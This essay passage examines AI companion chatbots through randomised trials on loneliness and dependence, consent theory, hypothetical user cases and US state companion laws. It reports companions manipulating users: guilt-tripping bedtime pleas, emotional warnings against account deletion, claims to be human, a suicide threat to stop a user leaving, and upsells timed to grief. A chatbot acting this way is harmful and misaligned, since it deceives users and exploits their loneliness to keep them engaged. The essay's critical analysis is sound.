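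People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. They also socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot. Critics of companions often cite this result, but it is a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Some people may have talked more because they were having a bad month.

Random assignment produced only tiny differences. People with personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, on a scale from 1 to 4, but 0.06 points less dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5. The expressive voice left people 0.03 points less lonely and 0.11 points less dependent than text did. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent talking, which the expressive voice had itself raised from 4.4 minutes a day to 6.2.

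Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all the groups over the month. No group went without a chatbot, so the season could have caused either change.

Critics worry about emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a companion that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other sources of support. The questionnaire in this trial measured part of this by asking whether people felt they needed the chatbot and were distressed without it. After a week the average score was 1.45 out of 5, so there was little dependence to study. The trial's main outcomes did not include enjoyment, so it cannot separate liking the chatbot from wanting it.

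### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues complained in their essay on socioaffective alignment that most research on how people respond to computers came from single sessions. Kirk and different co-authors then ran a longer trial, which they report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, sex and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

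The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. At one extreme it joked, confided in people and claimed to have feelings and experiences, and at the other it was cold and formal. They controlled this by adjusting the model's internal workings instead of giving it written instructions, so that participants could not persuade it to behave differently. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics.

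| What participants reported | Relationship-seeking chatbots compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points higher in the first session, 4 points higher in the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
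| Emotional health after four weeks | No difference |
| Loneliness and social ties after four weeks | No clear difference |

(The first four rows use scales from 0 to 100.)

The chatbots' early appeal faded, while sadness at parting grew over the month, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. The preference-shaping view depends on this kind of pattern. The researchers also sorted participants by how each person's answers changed, and found that 23% had come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one extra person showed this change. When the conversations also covered emotional topics, as they would with a real companion, there was one extra person for every 11.

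If liking and wanting each rose or fell at random, 25% of people would end up wanting their chatbot more and liking it less, so the 23% figure is less alarming than it looks. The difference between the chatbots is better evidence, but it is modest. A larger group, 45%, came to both like and want their chatbot more, as people usually do with a new friend or hobby.

It is also hard to measure how much people want a chatbot by asking about their sadness. Sadness rose with every version of the chatbot, including the coldest, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose a daily routine as well as a chatbot. The researchers therefore let participants choose to spend extra time saying goodbye. After a month, 44% did, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people in a separate trial who had talked to the chatbot only once. But people with relationship-seeking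 chatbots were not clearly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones.

The strongest evidence for the preference-shaping view is probably that people randomly assigned to a friendlier chatbot said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* found a similar shift in what people chose next. A defender of choice can answer that these people have learned something about their own tastes, like diners who want to go back to a good restaurant. That answer would be stronger if the friendlier chatbots had left people better off. They lifted people's mood a little after each conversation, but this faded over the weeks, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect on emotional health.

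Talking about feelings didn't help much either. People who discussed their emotional lives with the chatbot for a month ended up in slightly worse emotional health than people who argued with it about government policy. They were no worse off than people who had only one session, so the conversations may have been useless rather than harmful. But the one-session group came from a separate trial, and people were not randomly assigned between the two.

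Friendlier chatbots also made participants more inclined to think that AI is really conscious. After a month, the difference was about 5 points out of 100, although most of their users still thought AI wasn't conscious. Someone who suspects that her companion has feelings will presumably find it harder to leave.

Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot, and the most relationship-seeking version put people off. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model fell between the unaltered chatbot and the version that produced the most attachment.

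In all of these trials, participants used a chatbot far less than Ruth does. Four weeks of ten-minute conversations add up to about three and a half hours, a total she reaches on her second evening. The participants were also ordinary adults who talked to a chatbot because researchers paid them to, and a companion's keenest users may benefit or suffer more from it than the average person would.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

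Researchers can also study established users by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the sites.

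The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past about four people. They also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their general well-being and mood did not change detectably.

Few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as a recipe. ChatGPT may therefore displace human contact even when users form no attachment to it. A break from an AI companion could have a larger effect because it frees up whole evenings, or a smaller one because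 some users have nobody else to call.

The participants knew which group they were in, and those who stayed off AI for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus. The abstaining group was also more likely to complete the final survey (86%, against 74% of the comparison group). These are reasons to treat a small effect with caution, though Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they corrected for the dropouts.

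Two weeks after the break from ChatGPT ended, people who had stopped for longer scored higher on a questionnaire about whether their need for autonomy was being met, although there had been no difference when the break ended. The higher scores don't show that these people disapproved of ChatGPT, but they suggest that some effects of a break appear only later and that researchers who question people only on the last day will miss them.

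### What the trials have not measured

People who want to stop using a companion but can't rarely appear in these trials, which mostly recruited people with no strong attachment. They are easy to find elsewhere. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users. One wrote, "I want to stop and make friends in real life... but I can't." Another had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it. A third still craved it after almost half a year in a rehabilitation centre but was glad to be free of the need for it.

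These users are Frankfurt's unwilling addicts, and the product discouraged some of them from quitting. When one respondent tried to delete an account, Character.AI displayed a warning about losing "the love that we shared" and the memories.

Bhat counted signs of compulsive use or lost control in 77% of the responses. That rate can't be generalized to all users, because Bhat recruited on two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to give up Character.AI. On the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, fewer than one post in ten mentioned dependency or addiction. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate among users in general, and the gap between them shows how much the results depend on where researchers look. Bhat also didn't collect ages, so some respondents may have been children.

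Even in this group, many people had mixed feelings. One said of the chatbot that "it kept me from hurting myself some nights", but was frightened of needing something unreal so badly. Others said it had helped them open up. A count of harms and benefits would list a person with mixed feelings under both, without showing whether they approved of the attachment overall.

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) hypothesize how causes such as commercial incentives could give companions traits that lead to harm, and leave these hypotheses for others to test. They count someone as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. These two comparisons can give different results. A companion might leave Ruth better off than empty evenings would, but worse off than a companion that encouraged her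 to ring her sister. The experiments on loneliness mostly make the first comparison, and the trial of friendlier and colder chatbots makes something like the second.

One of the traits is that relationships with companions have no natural end. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it, and who was too troubled to talk to it the next day. A trial that stops on day 28 can hardly measure the effects of this trait, because it gives every relationship an ending that the product doesn't have. Knox and colleagues mention Tamagotchis, digital pets from the 1990s, some of which grew up, found a partner and left, and suggest that companions with a similar happy ending might be less distressing to give up.

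They also describe products that serve what a person wants now at the expense of what she wants to want, as a cigarette does for a smoker trying to quit. Whether a companion does this to Ruth depends on whether she approves of wanting it. Participants in the trials above were not asked whether they approved of wanting their companions.

### Asking before, during and after a break

Researchers could test this directly by recruiting adults who have used a companion for months and randomly assigning half of them to stop for several weeks while the rest continue. They would ask everyone the same questions before the break, during it, at its end, and some weeks after the companion's return. They would ask separately how much people enjoy the companion, how strongly they want to talk to it, and whether, all things considered, they approve of its place in their lives. They should also ask whether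 people approve of how the attachment formed, since Ruth might be glad of her companion and still resent the notifications.

Suppose that Ruth approves of her attachment at the start. What happens next could count for either side:

| Her approval during the break | Her approval once the companion is back | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | She stands by the attachment, which supports the choice view |
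| Falls | Stays low | Distance let her see something she rejects, which supports the preference-shaping view |
| Falls | Rises again | Her approval depends on using the companion, so neither answer is clearly the right one |

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a woman who had begun to doubt her relationship with an AI companion but found she could not stay away for even a few days, because she had nobody to tell when she came across something fun or good to eat. She compared it to taking drugs, but people also miss their husbands, so her longing would not count against her approval of the attachment. A man in the same study gave up his companion out of shame, went back out of loneliness, and thought he would need it less if he had a fuller social life. It is hard to say whether he endorsed the attachment, since he might have approved of it as the best thing available to him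 and still wished for something better.

Disapproval during the break could mislead as well. Someone who can't have her companion may decide that she never thought much of it. The later questions help because that kind of disapproval should fade when the companion comes back, whereas a considered change of mind might last. The people who carry on as usual are also needed, because being asked repeatedly about an attachment could itself change how people see it.

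The companion would have to send no messages during the break, including notifications saying that it missed the user, and participants should answer questions without consulting another chatbot. The hardest problem is finding the right participants. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the most attached users of companions would probably refuse. Some of them should refuse, because it would be wrong for an experiment to take a companion away from someone who says it stops them from hurting themselves. Researchers could offer such people a shorter break that they can end at any time, or follow those who have already decided to stop. The second approach lacks random assignment, so it would raise the same doubts about cause and effect as the surveys.

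## Whether informed consent answers the charge

Nobody has yet run that experiment. A defender of choice may think nobody needs to, because Ruth has already agreed to the very thing the critics complain about. The argument compares a companion to a play:

1. If an adult knows that someone is working on her feelings and agrees to it, she has no complaint when it succeeds. This is why nobody can reasonably blame a theatre for making her cry.
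2. An adult who opens a companion app knows that she is talking to a machine, and that a company built it to charm her.
3. By using the app, she agrees to its charm.
4. Therefore she has no complaint when it charms her.

The first step is sound, because consent of this kind releases other people from duties they would otherwise have. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls it permissive consent. It lets a surgeon cut a patient open, and it can cover influence too, since a smoker who pays a hypnotist to put him off cigarettes has no complaint if it works. The problem is what Ruth knows and what she has agreed to.

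### What users know

Users generally know they are talking to a machine. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one side of a political question. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content came from AI, and a third saw the notice together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the side it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. In every group, 98% or 99% knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

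Knowing that the chatbot was an AI did not protect them. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, and people who saw only the AI notice moved 13.1. Those who had read the instructions moved 6.3 points and found the conversation more manipulative. The figures may not carry over to companions, because these were short conversations about policy and the warning might have less effect if people saw it every night. But Ruth can likewise know that her companion is a machine without knowing what the provider trains it to do, and the experiment suggests that knowing what it is trained to do matters more.

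The phrase "built to charm her" blurs this difference. Ruth may think it means that the provider wants her to have a pleasant evening, when the provider trains the companion on whether she writes back. Bhat points out that Character.AI's users can rarely see how the characters are created, tuned or moderated, and argues that this hinders informed consent.

A defender of choice can reply that nobody understands everything they agree to. The philosophers Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich argue in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that a person needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. A cancer patient can consent to an experimental injection even if it has risks that no scientist has discovered. By this standard, Ruth doesn't need to understand reward models to give her consent.

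The same paper also supports the critics. Suppose the doctor knows of a further risk, has reason to think the patient would care about it, and doesn't tell him. Millum and Bromwich hold that his consent is then invalid, because she is controlling his decision by choosing what he hears. It would be different if she didn't mention that the head of the study had a beard, and he was terrified of beards, because she would have had no reason to think this mattered to him.

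A provider that has measured how long each kind of goodbye keeps people talking, but keeps the results secret, is much more like the doctor who hides a risk. It could hardly claim that users wouldn't care, because people reacted so differently to the political chatbot once they knew its purpose. A provider that has never measured this is in a better position, unless it deliberately avoided finding out.

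Users also cannot know beforehand what a year with a companion will do to them. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* discusses a similar problem in medicine, where a doctor can disclose every detail of a treatment and the patient may still not understand what it will be like. Millum and Bromwich think that a virgin can still consent to sex, and anyone who defends users' choice to have a companion should agree, since otherwise nobody could consent to marriage. But a large provider has seen many users go through that year. If it knows that a good number of them lose interest in their friends, it can warn new users of this on the first day.

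### The comparison with fiction

In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) use a distinction from Shevlin to separate companions from fiction. A player who treats a video-game character as a person does so ironically, because she knows the character and its history are make-believe. Companies design conversational AI so that people will treat it as a person in earnest. Even without that design, people can become attached to machines they would never mistake for humans. Teo and colleagues mention soldiers who held funerals for their bomb-disposal robots.

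But strong feelings don't prove that someone has stopped playing. Theatre audiences cry real tears over people they know don't exist. A better test is what the feeling is used for. An audience that pities a beggar in the third act is getting what it paid for. If the actor came round at the interval, still in his rags, and used that pity to sell programmes at $40 each, people could fairly say they hadn't agreed to this. Ruth's guilt at bedtime is more like the programme buyer's, because it makes her give up something outside the story.

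A theatregoer who fears that an actor is really hurt can also ask an usher, but a companion's user may have only the character to ask. When Phillips asked a Kindroid chatbot whether it was human, it said that it was "born human" and could bleed. A Nomi chatbot said that it definitely thought it was human. When Phillips then asked whether anyone on the platform was AI, it said that it was a Nomi but couldn't say whether it was truly an AI.

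The Kindroid character was apparently a time traveller, so its answer may have been part of the story. But a confused user who asks sincerely could get the same answer. Bromwich and Millum argue elsewhere that deceiving people about what they are agreeing to can invalidate their consent, and a user who believes the chatbot's answer lacks the knowledge that the theatre argument relies on. If Ruth asks out of curiosity and knows the answer is false, her consent is still valid, but the provider is still offering a product that gives a deceptive answer to a plain question.

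### What she agreed to, and for how long

Consent usually covers only specific acts. In one of Millum and Bromwich's examples, a patient who lets his doctor draw blood has not agreed to a hug. Doctor and patient must share an understanding of what the permission covers, though much of that understanding comes from the setting. Anyone in a clinic, for example, takes "needle" to mean a medical needle without being told.

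By signing up for a companion, Ruth agreed to warmth, jokes and questions about her day, but not to a guilt trip whenever she goes to bed. Similarly, a woman who agrees to go out with a man hasn't agreed to let him sulk. The provider could mention guilt trips in its terms of service, but if it knows that hardly anyone reads them, it can't honestly claim that it and Ruth share an understanding of what she agreed to.

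Even if she had agreed to the pleas, she might withdraw her agreement by saying goodnight. The law on confinement is loosely analogous. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that an adult who lacks the mental capacity to decide about her care can consent to confinement by showing that she is content. Wells (2026) argues in *Contentment is not consent* that the court was wrong, because consent is an act and contentment is only a feeling. He adds that consent to a continuing arrangement must also continue, and that the person can withdraw it at any moment.

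Ruth has full capacity and nobody is confining her. But if Wells is right about consent in general, Ruth's five-star rating doesn't show that she agreed to the pleas, and her agreement when she signed up doesn't settle what the companion may do tonight.

Still, people often say "I should go" and stay another hour, and a host who answers "So soon?" hasn't violated anyone's consent. It seems fairest to say that a goodbye permits one friendly reply but withdraws consent to any effort to keep the person from leaving. A second goodbye is clearer. Most of the people who kept typing after Jessie's manipulative replies said again that they were leaving, so a companion's carrying on after that could not be excused as a misunderstanding.

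### Agreement that the influence produced

If the plea needed Ruth's permission, she had to give it before she received the plea. The provider might answer that she did agree in the end, because she read the plea and chose to stay. But her later choice can't count as that permission, just as a signature that a salesman gets by lying doesn't give him permission for the lie.

The problem is harder when the influence has lasted a year and Ruth sincerely says she is happy with everything the companion does. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks when people can consent based on preferences they formed under unjust social pressure. He imagines someone who offers a guest an ornament because a bullying family punished their every selfish wish until they had none left. The generosity is genuine, but Pettigrew thinks it would still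 be somewhat wrong for the guest to take the ornament.

Pettigrew compares this with the case of Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and from society. Looking after the child makes Holt pay attention to it, and Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew regards the consent as fully effective, because Holt was free to make up their own mind. Punishment leaves a person little of that freedom, and someone who hears only one side lacks the means to use it.

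This is a useful way to sort companions, even though a company's influence is not the kind of social injustice Pettigrew has in mind. If Ruth came to love her evenings in by paying attention to them, her present consent counts for a lot. It counts for less if the companion turned cold whenever she had seen her friends, or told her for a year that her friends were dull.

### Five cases

The three views agree more often about particular cases than their general statements suggest.

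Martin is 38 and divorced. Whenever he asks, his AI companion tells him it is software. Its provider publishes what it trains the companion to do, and he can leave easily. After two years he prefers an evening with it to a date, and he deletes his dating apps.

This is permissible on the choice view, since Martin knows what he is doing and no stranger has a right to his company. The manipulation view gives no grounds for objection either, because the companion won him over by being good company. Someone who holds the preference-shaping view will ask whether he came to his new taste as Holt did, and whether the provider would care if it made him miserable. If the answers are good, the provider hasn't wronged him. His sister may still think, perhaps rightly, that he is missing something.

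Priya designs apps for a living. When she says goodnight to her AI companion and it makes a scripted plea for her to stay, she recognises the plea immediately and has a fair idea why it is there. She still feels a pang, and about once a week she stays another ten minutes.

This case gives the theatre argument its best chance of excusing the plea, because Priya knows about the tactic as well as knowing that she is talking to a machine. Millum and Bromwich discuss a doctor who hides a risk that her patient has already heard about. They think that his consent is valid, though she has treated him disrespectfully by trying to control him. A defender of choice could say that Priya's provider does no worse. But Priya still feels the pang despite knowing the tactic, whereas the doctor's silence was harmless because her patient already knew the risk. The plea is therefore still wrong on most accounts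 of manipulation. The preference-shaping view hardly applies to ten minutes a week, unless Priya begins to dread leaving.

The provider may cite Priya's continued use of the app as evidence of consent. That evidence would be stronger if she could switch off the plea and keep everything else. If she can't, her continued use shows only that she likes the companion more than she dislikes the plea.

Elena turns on a setting that makes her companion jealous. Many people seem to want this. When Bhat searched Character.AI for "boyfriend", the prominent results included "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend". But after the experiment with Jessie, one participant, who had not asked for this behavior, complained on Reddit that the chatbot had become "suddenly possessive and clingy", according to De Freitas and colleagues.

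Whether Elena asked for the jealousy is nearly decisive for the choice view and matters a good deal to the manipulation view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it damages autonomy can hold that it isn't wrong in the forms an autonomous person would agree to, including those that romance requires. Elena consented to a scene about an imaginary rival, which doesn't obviously cover messages that arrive while she is out with a real friend, or a quarrel that she must pay to end. She also needs a way to stop the jealousy without persuading the character, because a jealous character will naturally object. Defenders of the preference-shaping view may worry that she will come to expect jealousy from men, though the same worry would apply to many novels.

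Ruth's AI companion makes her feel guilty until she calls her sister. They have a good talk, and Ruth is glad she called.

The preference-shaping view is the most favourable here, because the companion is strengthening a tie that Ruth values. On the manipulation view, it has still wronged her to some extent. Massimo Renzo argues that a person who manipulates someone for her own good treats her happiness as a goal, but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. For a defender of choice, the answer depends on whether Ruth asked for help. If she had told the companion to nag her every Sunday, it was doing as she wished. Otherwise it was interfering for her own good, and it may not have known enough to do so, since some people have good reasons not to ring their sisters. In any case, it could have given her a good reason to call by reminding her that her sister had rung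 twice that week.

George's wife died nine days ago. At three in the morning, he tells his AI companion that he can't bear the silence in the flat. It offers him a voice upgrade for $15 a month and makes only true claims about it.

A defender of choice can't dismiss George's consent just because he is grieving. He understands the offer, and the voice may comfort him. But Feinberg would give a choice less weight the less voluntary it is, so a monthly fee that George can cancel is easier to defend than $600 for a lifetime subscription. Teo and colleagues quote another relevant point from Feinberg, that people can exploit brief states of mind such as grief.

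On the manipulation view, it is objectionable for the provider to time the offer for three in the morning because the bereaved buy more then. The offer is less objectionable if George asked whether the companion could speak. On the preference-shaping view, the first weeks matter because they may settle whom he turns to for years. All three views give the provider a reason to wait, though they may differ on whether the sale is valid. Validity matters in practice because, as Millum and Bromwich observe, someone whose consent to give a thing away was invalid has grounds to ask for it back, even when the person who took it acted in good faith. If the sale was invalid, George would likewise have grounds to ask for his money back.

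### Loneliness and capacity

Lonely and grieving people can usually consent, though George's case might suggest otherwise. Under English law, as Wells describes it, capacity depends on whether someone can understand the relevant facts, retain them, and use or weigh them. A lonely woman can normally do all of this as well as anyone else. To say that she can't would be insulting, and it would give other people authority over the rest of her life too.

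A lonely user who has given informed consent may still be easier to pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that social and emotional desperation makes people more vulnerable to threats to make a bad situation worse. A companion that says it may not be there tomorrow will frighten someone who has nobody else much more than someone with many friends.

Wells shows that English courts examine apparent consent more sceptically the more vulnerable the person is. For example, parents who agree to let a local authority accommodate their child because it has threatened them with proceedings may not have really consented, even though they have no mental impairment. The High Court can also protect adults who have capacity but cannot choose freely because they are under pressure. Loneliness is best understood in the same way. Ruth's loneliness does not remove her capacity, but it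 gives the provider stronger duties, above all a duty not to exploit it to keep her using the service.

A provider can't meet these duties just by screening people when they join. Teo and colleagues argue that the law usually protects people whose vulnerability can be identified beforehand, such as children, whereas a companion's user may become vulnerable through the relationship. Ruth had friends when she signed up, but a year later she sees less of them, and the companion has a record of what frightens her. Some manipulation also increases vulnerability by teaching a person to doubt her own judgement, which makes her easier to manipulate again.

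A user's original consent becomes less reliable as she comes to need the companion more, because she gave it when leaving would have been easy. The provider has even less reason to rely on that consent if the provider helped make leaving hard. A dependent user may still be able to consent, just as husbands and wives who depend heavily on each other agree to things every day. But the provider should ask her again, at a time when she isn't trying to go to bed.

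### Why children are different

Defenders of choice make an exception for children because their argument depends on a person's ability to weigh a decision and stand by it. Wells quotes a warning from the English authorities that a child's seemingly free decision to accept confinement "may be quickly revised and/or reversed". The usual solution is to let parents decide, but under English law a parent cannot consent to confinement on behalf of a 16-year-old. So even a defender of choice can doubt whether a parent's permission would justify everything an AI companion might do to a teenager.

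Critics of manipulation have a simpler reason, that children have had less practice at recognising sales tactics. On the preference-shaping view, the difficulty is deeper because Ruth can judge her new tastes by her old ones, while a 13-year-old is still acquiring the tastes and values she would judge by. Bhat, drawing on the psychologist Erik Erikson, describes adolescence as a critical period for forming an identity. This is also a reason to let teenagers play roles and write stories, which can help them find out who they are. The concern about identity counts most heavily against a character that a company has tuned to keep them talking.

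A user's eighteenth birthday therefore matters much more to defenders of choice than to critics of manipulation. Defenders of choice begin to protect her decisions when she turns eighteen, but her age doesn't make the companion's bedtime plea any less manipulative.

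## Remedies the views share

People who disagree about why the bedtime plea is wrong can still support the same rule against it. A defender of choice wants Ruth's decision to go to bed respected, a critic of manipulation objects to how the companion tries to influence her, and someone worried about preference shaping wants her evenings to stay open to other people. Legislators don't have to choose between these reasons, and most of the rules they have passed so far at least partly address all three.

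Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. All except New York's and Rhode Island's add protections for minors, and several prohibit chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

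The two best-known laws cover different products. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which probably includes ChatGPT. New York's definition, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. A provider could argue that this exempts its general assistant, although most people who use AI for company use general assistants.

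| | California's SB 243 | New York's companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 |
| Notice that it is an AI | When a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and always for known minors | For everyone, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Crisis protocol | Required, and the provider must publish it | Required |
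| Who can take the provider to court | Anyone the violation injures, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The state attorney general |

### Telling users it is an AI

A notice that the companion is software gives users one of the facts they need for informed consent, so defenders of choice support it. It also makes it harder for a provider to pass software off as a person. Critics of manipulation would condemn that deception, though some would class it as lying rather than manipulation.

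Most users gain little from being told that a companion is an AI because they already know. In the experiment with political chatbots, a label did not weaken the chatbot's influence, but showing people its instructions did. Yet neither California's law nor New York's requires providers to tell users what they train their companions to do.

People also become attached to things they know are machines. Figueroa (2026) recounts in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private, though she knew it was a program. In experiments in the 1990s, people treated different voices from one computer as different individuals, though they also knew they were dealing with a machine.

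A notice helps most when the user is confused, but California's rule doesn't stop the character from claiming to be human. A Kindroid character could go on telling adults that it was born human and can bleed, as long as a clear notice disclosed that it was an AI. Washington's law will go further by requiring providers to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human. This may also force Character.AI's Oscar Wilde to break character when someone asks.

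The repeated reminders come too late for many people. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets the interval at three hours, but Ruth stops after two, which is also the daily average for Character.AI's active users. No published trial seems to have tested whether such reminders shorten sessions. Slightly slower replies shortened conversations on Chai, so small annoyances can have an effect, but a reminder every three hours is a different sort of annoyance.

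Reminders might also hurt some people. A man who talks to a companion because nobody else will listen already knows that it isn't human, and being told again may upset him. Where the law allows, a large provider could test this by showing the reminder to a random half of its adult users and comparing how long they stay and how they feel afterwards with the other half.

### Letting people leave

All three views support making it easy for Ruth to leave the companion. Her continued use is evidence of consent only if she could stop without much trouble. An easy exit also gives the companion fewer chances to use her kindness to keep her from leaving. Time away lets her find out whether she still prefers the companion to her friends.

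Besides covering the end of a conversation, an exit rule could let users turn off notifications, cancel a subscription as easily as they started it, and delete an account without reading about "the love that we shared". SB 243 and New York's companion law contain no such rule for adults, though general consumer law may cover cancellation. California's newer law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives children more protection. From July 2027, providers must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from suggesting that a child needs to return frequently or discouraging the child from taking breaks.

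The gap for adults is surprising, because an easy exit takes nothing away from a contented user. The provider loses some subscribers, but mainly people who had already decided to go.

Making an app easy to leave does little for people who can't stay away. The Character.AI user deleted the app three times and still came back. An easy exit does nothing in the case of Martin, who prefers his companion to dating and has no wish to leave. It also does little against the curiosity hook, because a person who stays to hear one more thing could have closed the app at any time.

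### Crisis protocols

When a user mentions suicide, a crisis protocol has the companion refer him to a helpline, which he is free to ignore. This interferes much less than Mill's passer-by, who seizes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Even a strict defender of choice can accept the protocol, because a suicidal wish may be brief and the user may be in no state to weigh it.

How well a protocol protects users against manipulation depends on its wording. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, requires the provider to make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to what the user says about suicide or self-harm. California's protocol must also prevent the companion from producing suicidal content. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed had a companion that threatened to kill itself if she left. That threat would arguably come under California's rule, but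 it would come under New York's only if she had said something similar about herself.

From July 2027, providers in California must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They don't have to report what happened next, so a high number could reflect careful detection, many desperate users or many false alarms. Oregon's law is stricter, requiring providers to offer further help based on clinical best practice if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

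A protocol does not help Ruth, who is increasingly isolated but in no danger. It could also make things worse for some people if the companion offers them only a referral. The Reddit member who used a companion to help prevent self-harm presumably wanted a conversation as well as a phone number.

### Posing as a professional

If a companion says it is a licensed therapist, the user is mistaken about what she is getting, so her consent to its advice is defective. The false title also gives her a bad reason to trust it. Defenders of choice and critics of manipulation can therefore both support a ban on such claims. Colorado's ban covers claims to be a dietitian or lawyer as well as a health care provider. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight more state laws that deal only with mental health chatbots.

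Most of these rules govern what the chatbot claims to be. A companion can still give the same advice while presenting itself as a friend, and some users may trust it more that way. SB 1119 is stricter about children. Unless the companion is a regulated medical device, the provider must take reasonable measures to stop it from trying to diagnose or treat a child, whatever it claims to be.

That rule closes the loophole, but providers still have to work out when comforting an anxious 15-year-old becomes treatment. Neither kind of rule does much to prevent preference shaping, since Ruth's companion changed her tastes without claiming any qualifications.

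### Advertising

Users can easily recognise an advert beside a chat, but they may miss one inside a companion's reply. Figueroa argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in these conversations, because users reasonably think they are confiding in someone when they are hearing a sales pitch. One such advert may do little economic harm, but Figueroa thinks widespread use would corrupt this kind of conversation as a whole.

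Labelling an advert should work better than labelling the companion as an AI, because the user then knows what the message is for. People who knew the political chatbot's purpose resisted it better. This suggests that Ruth would be more careful about the mattress if she knew someone had paid for the companion to mention it, although the experiment didn't test adverts in companions. The label would also let her agree to hear the pitch, which she can't do if she doesn't know it is one.

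Labelling an advert wouldn't remove the companion's advantage of knowing the user well. It may have heard about her bad back for a year, and it can show her the advert on an evening when she is feeling low. SB 1119 deals with part of this problem for children. From July 2027, providers must label adverts shown to children, and may not sell children's personal information or target adverts using what children have said about themselves. But a provider may still use an interest in a product that a child expresses during the session, so a boy who says he wants football boots can see an advert for some.

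SB 1119 also covers companions that ask a child for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. A label would be useless here, because the companion is openly asking for money. Adults face such requests too, and Figueroa mentions a married man who spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. None of the four principles that Tobey and colleagues draw from the twelve state laws is about advertising, and those laws' restrictions on manipulative engagement mostly apply to minors.

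### Protecting minors in California

SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records votes of 39 to 0 and 64 to 4 in favour of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

From July 2027, settings that only a parent can change will turn off notifications and the companion's memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway on memory for those aged 16 and over. They will also end a child's session after an hour and limit use to two hours a day. Providers must take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to have emotions, showing romantic interest in a child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

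The time limits are useful to people who worry about preference shaping, because they reduce the companion's influence without requiring anyone to find a harmful message. The rules on what the companion may say are more useful to critics of manipulation. Defenders of choice can accept both measures, because a parent can relax the settings and because they never claimed that a 13-year-old's choice should settle the matter.

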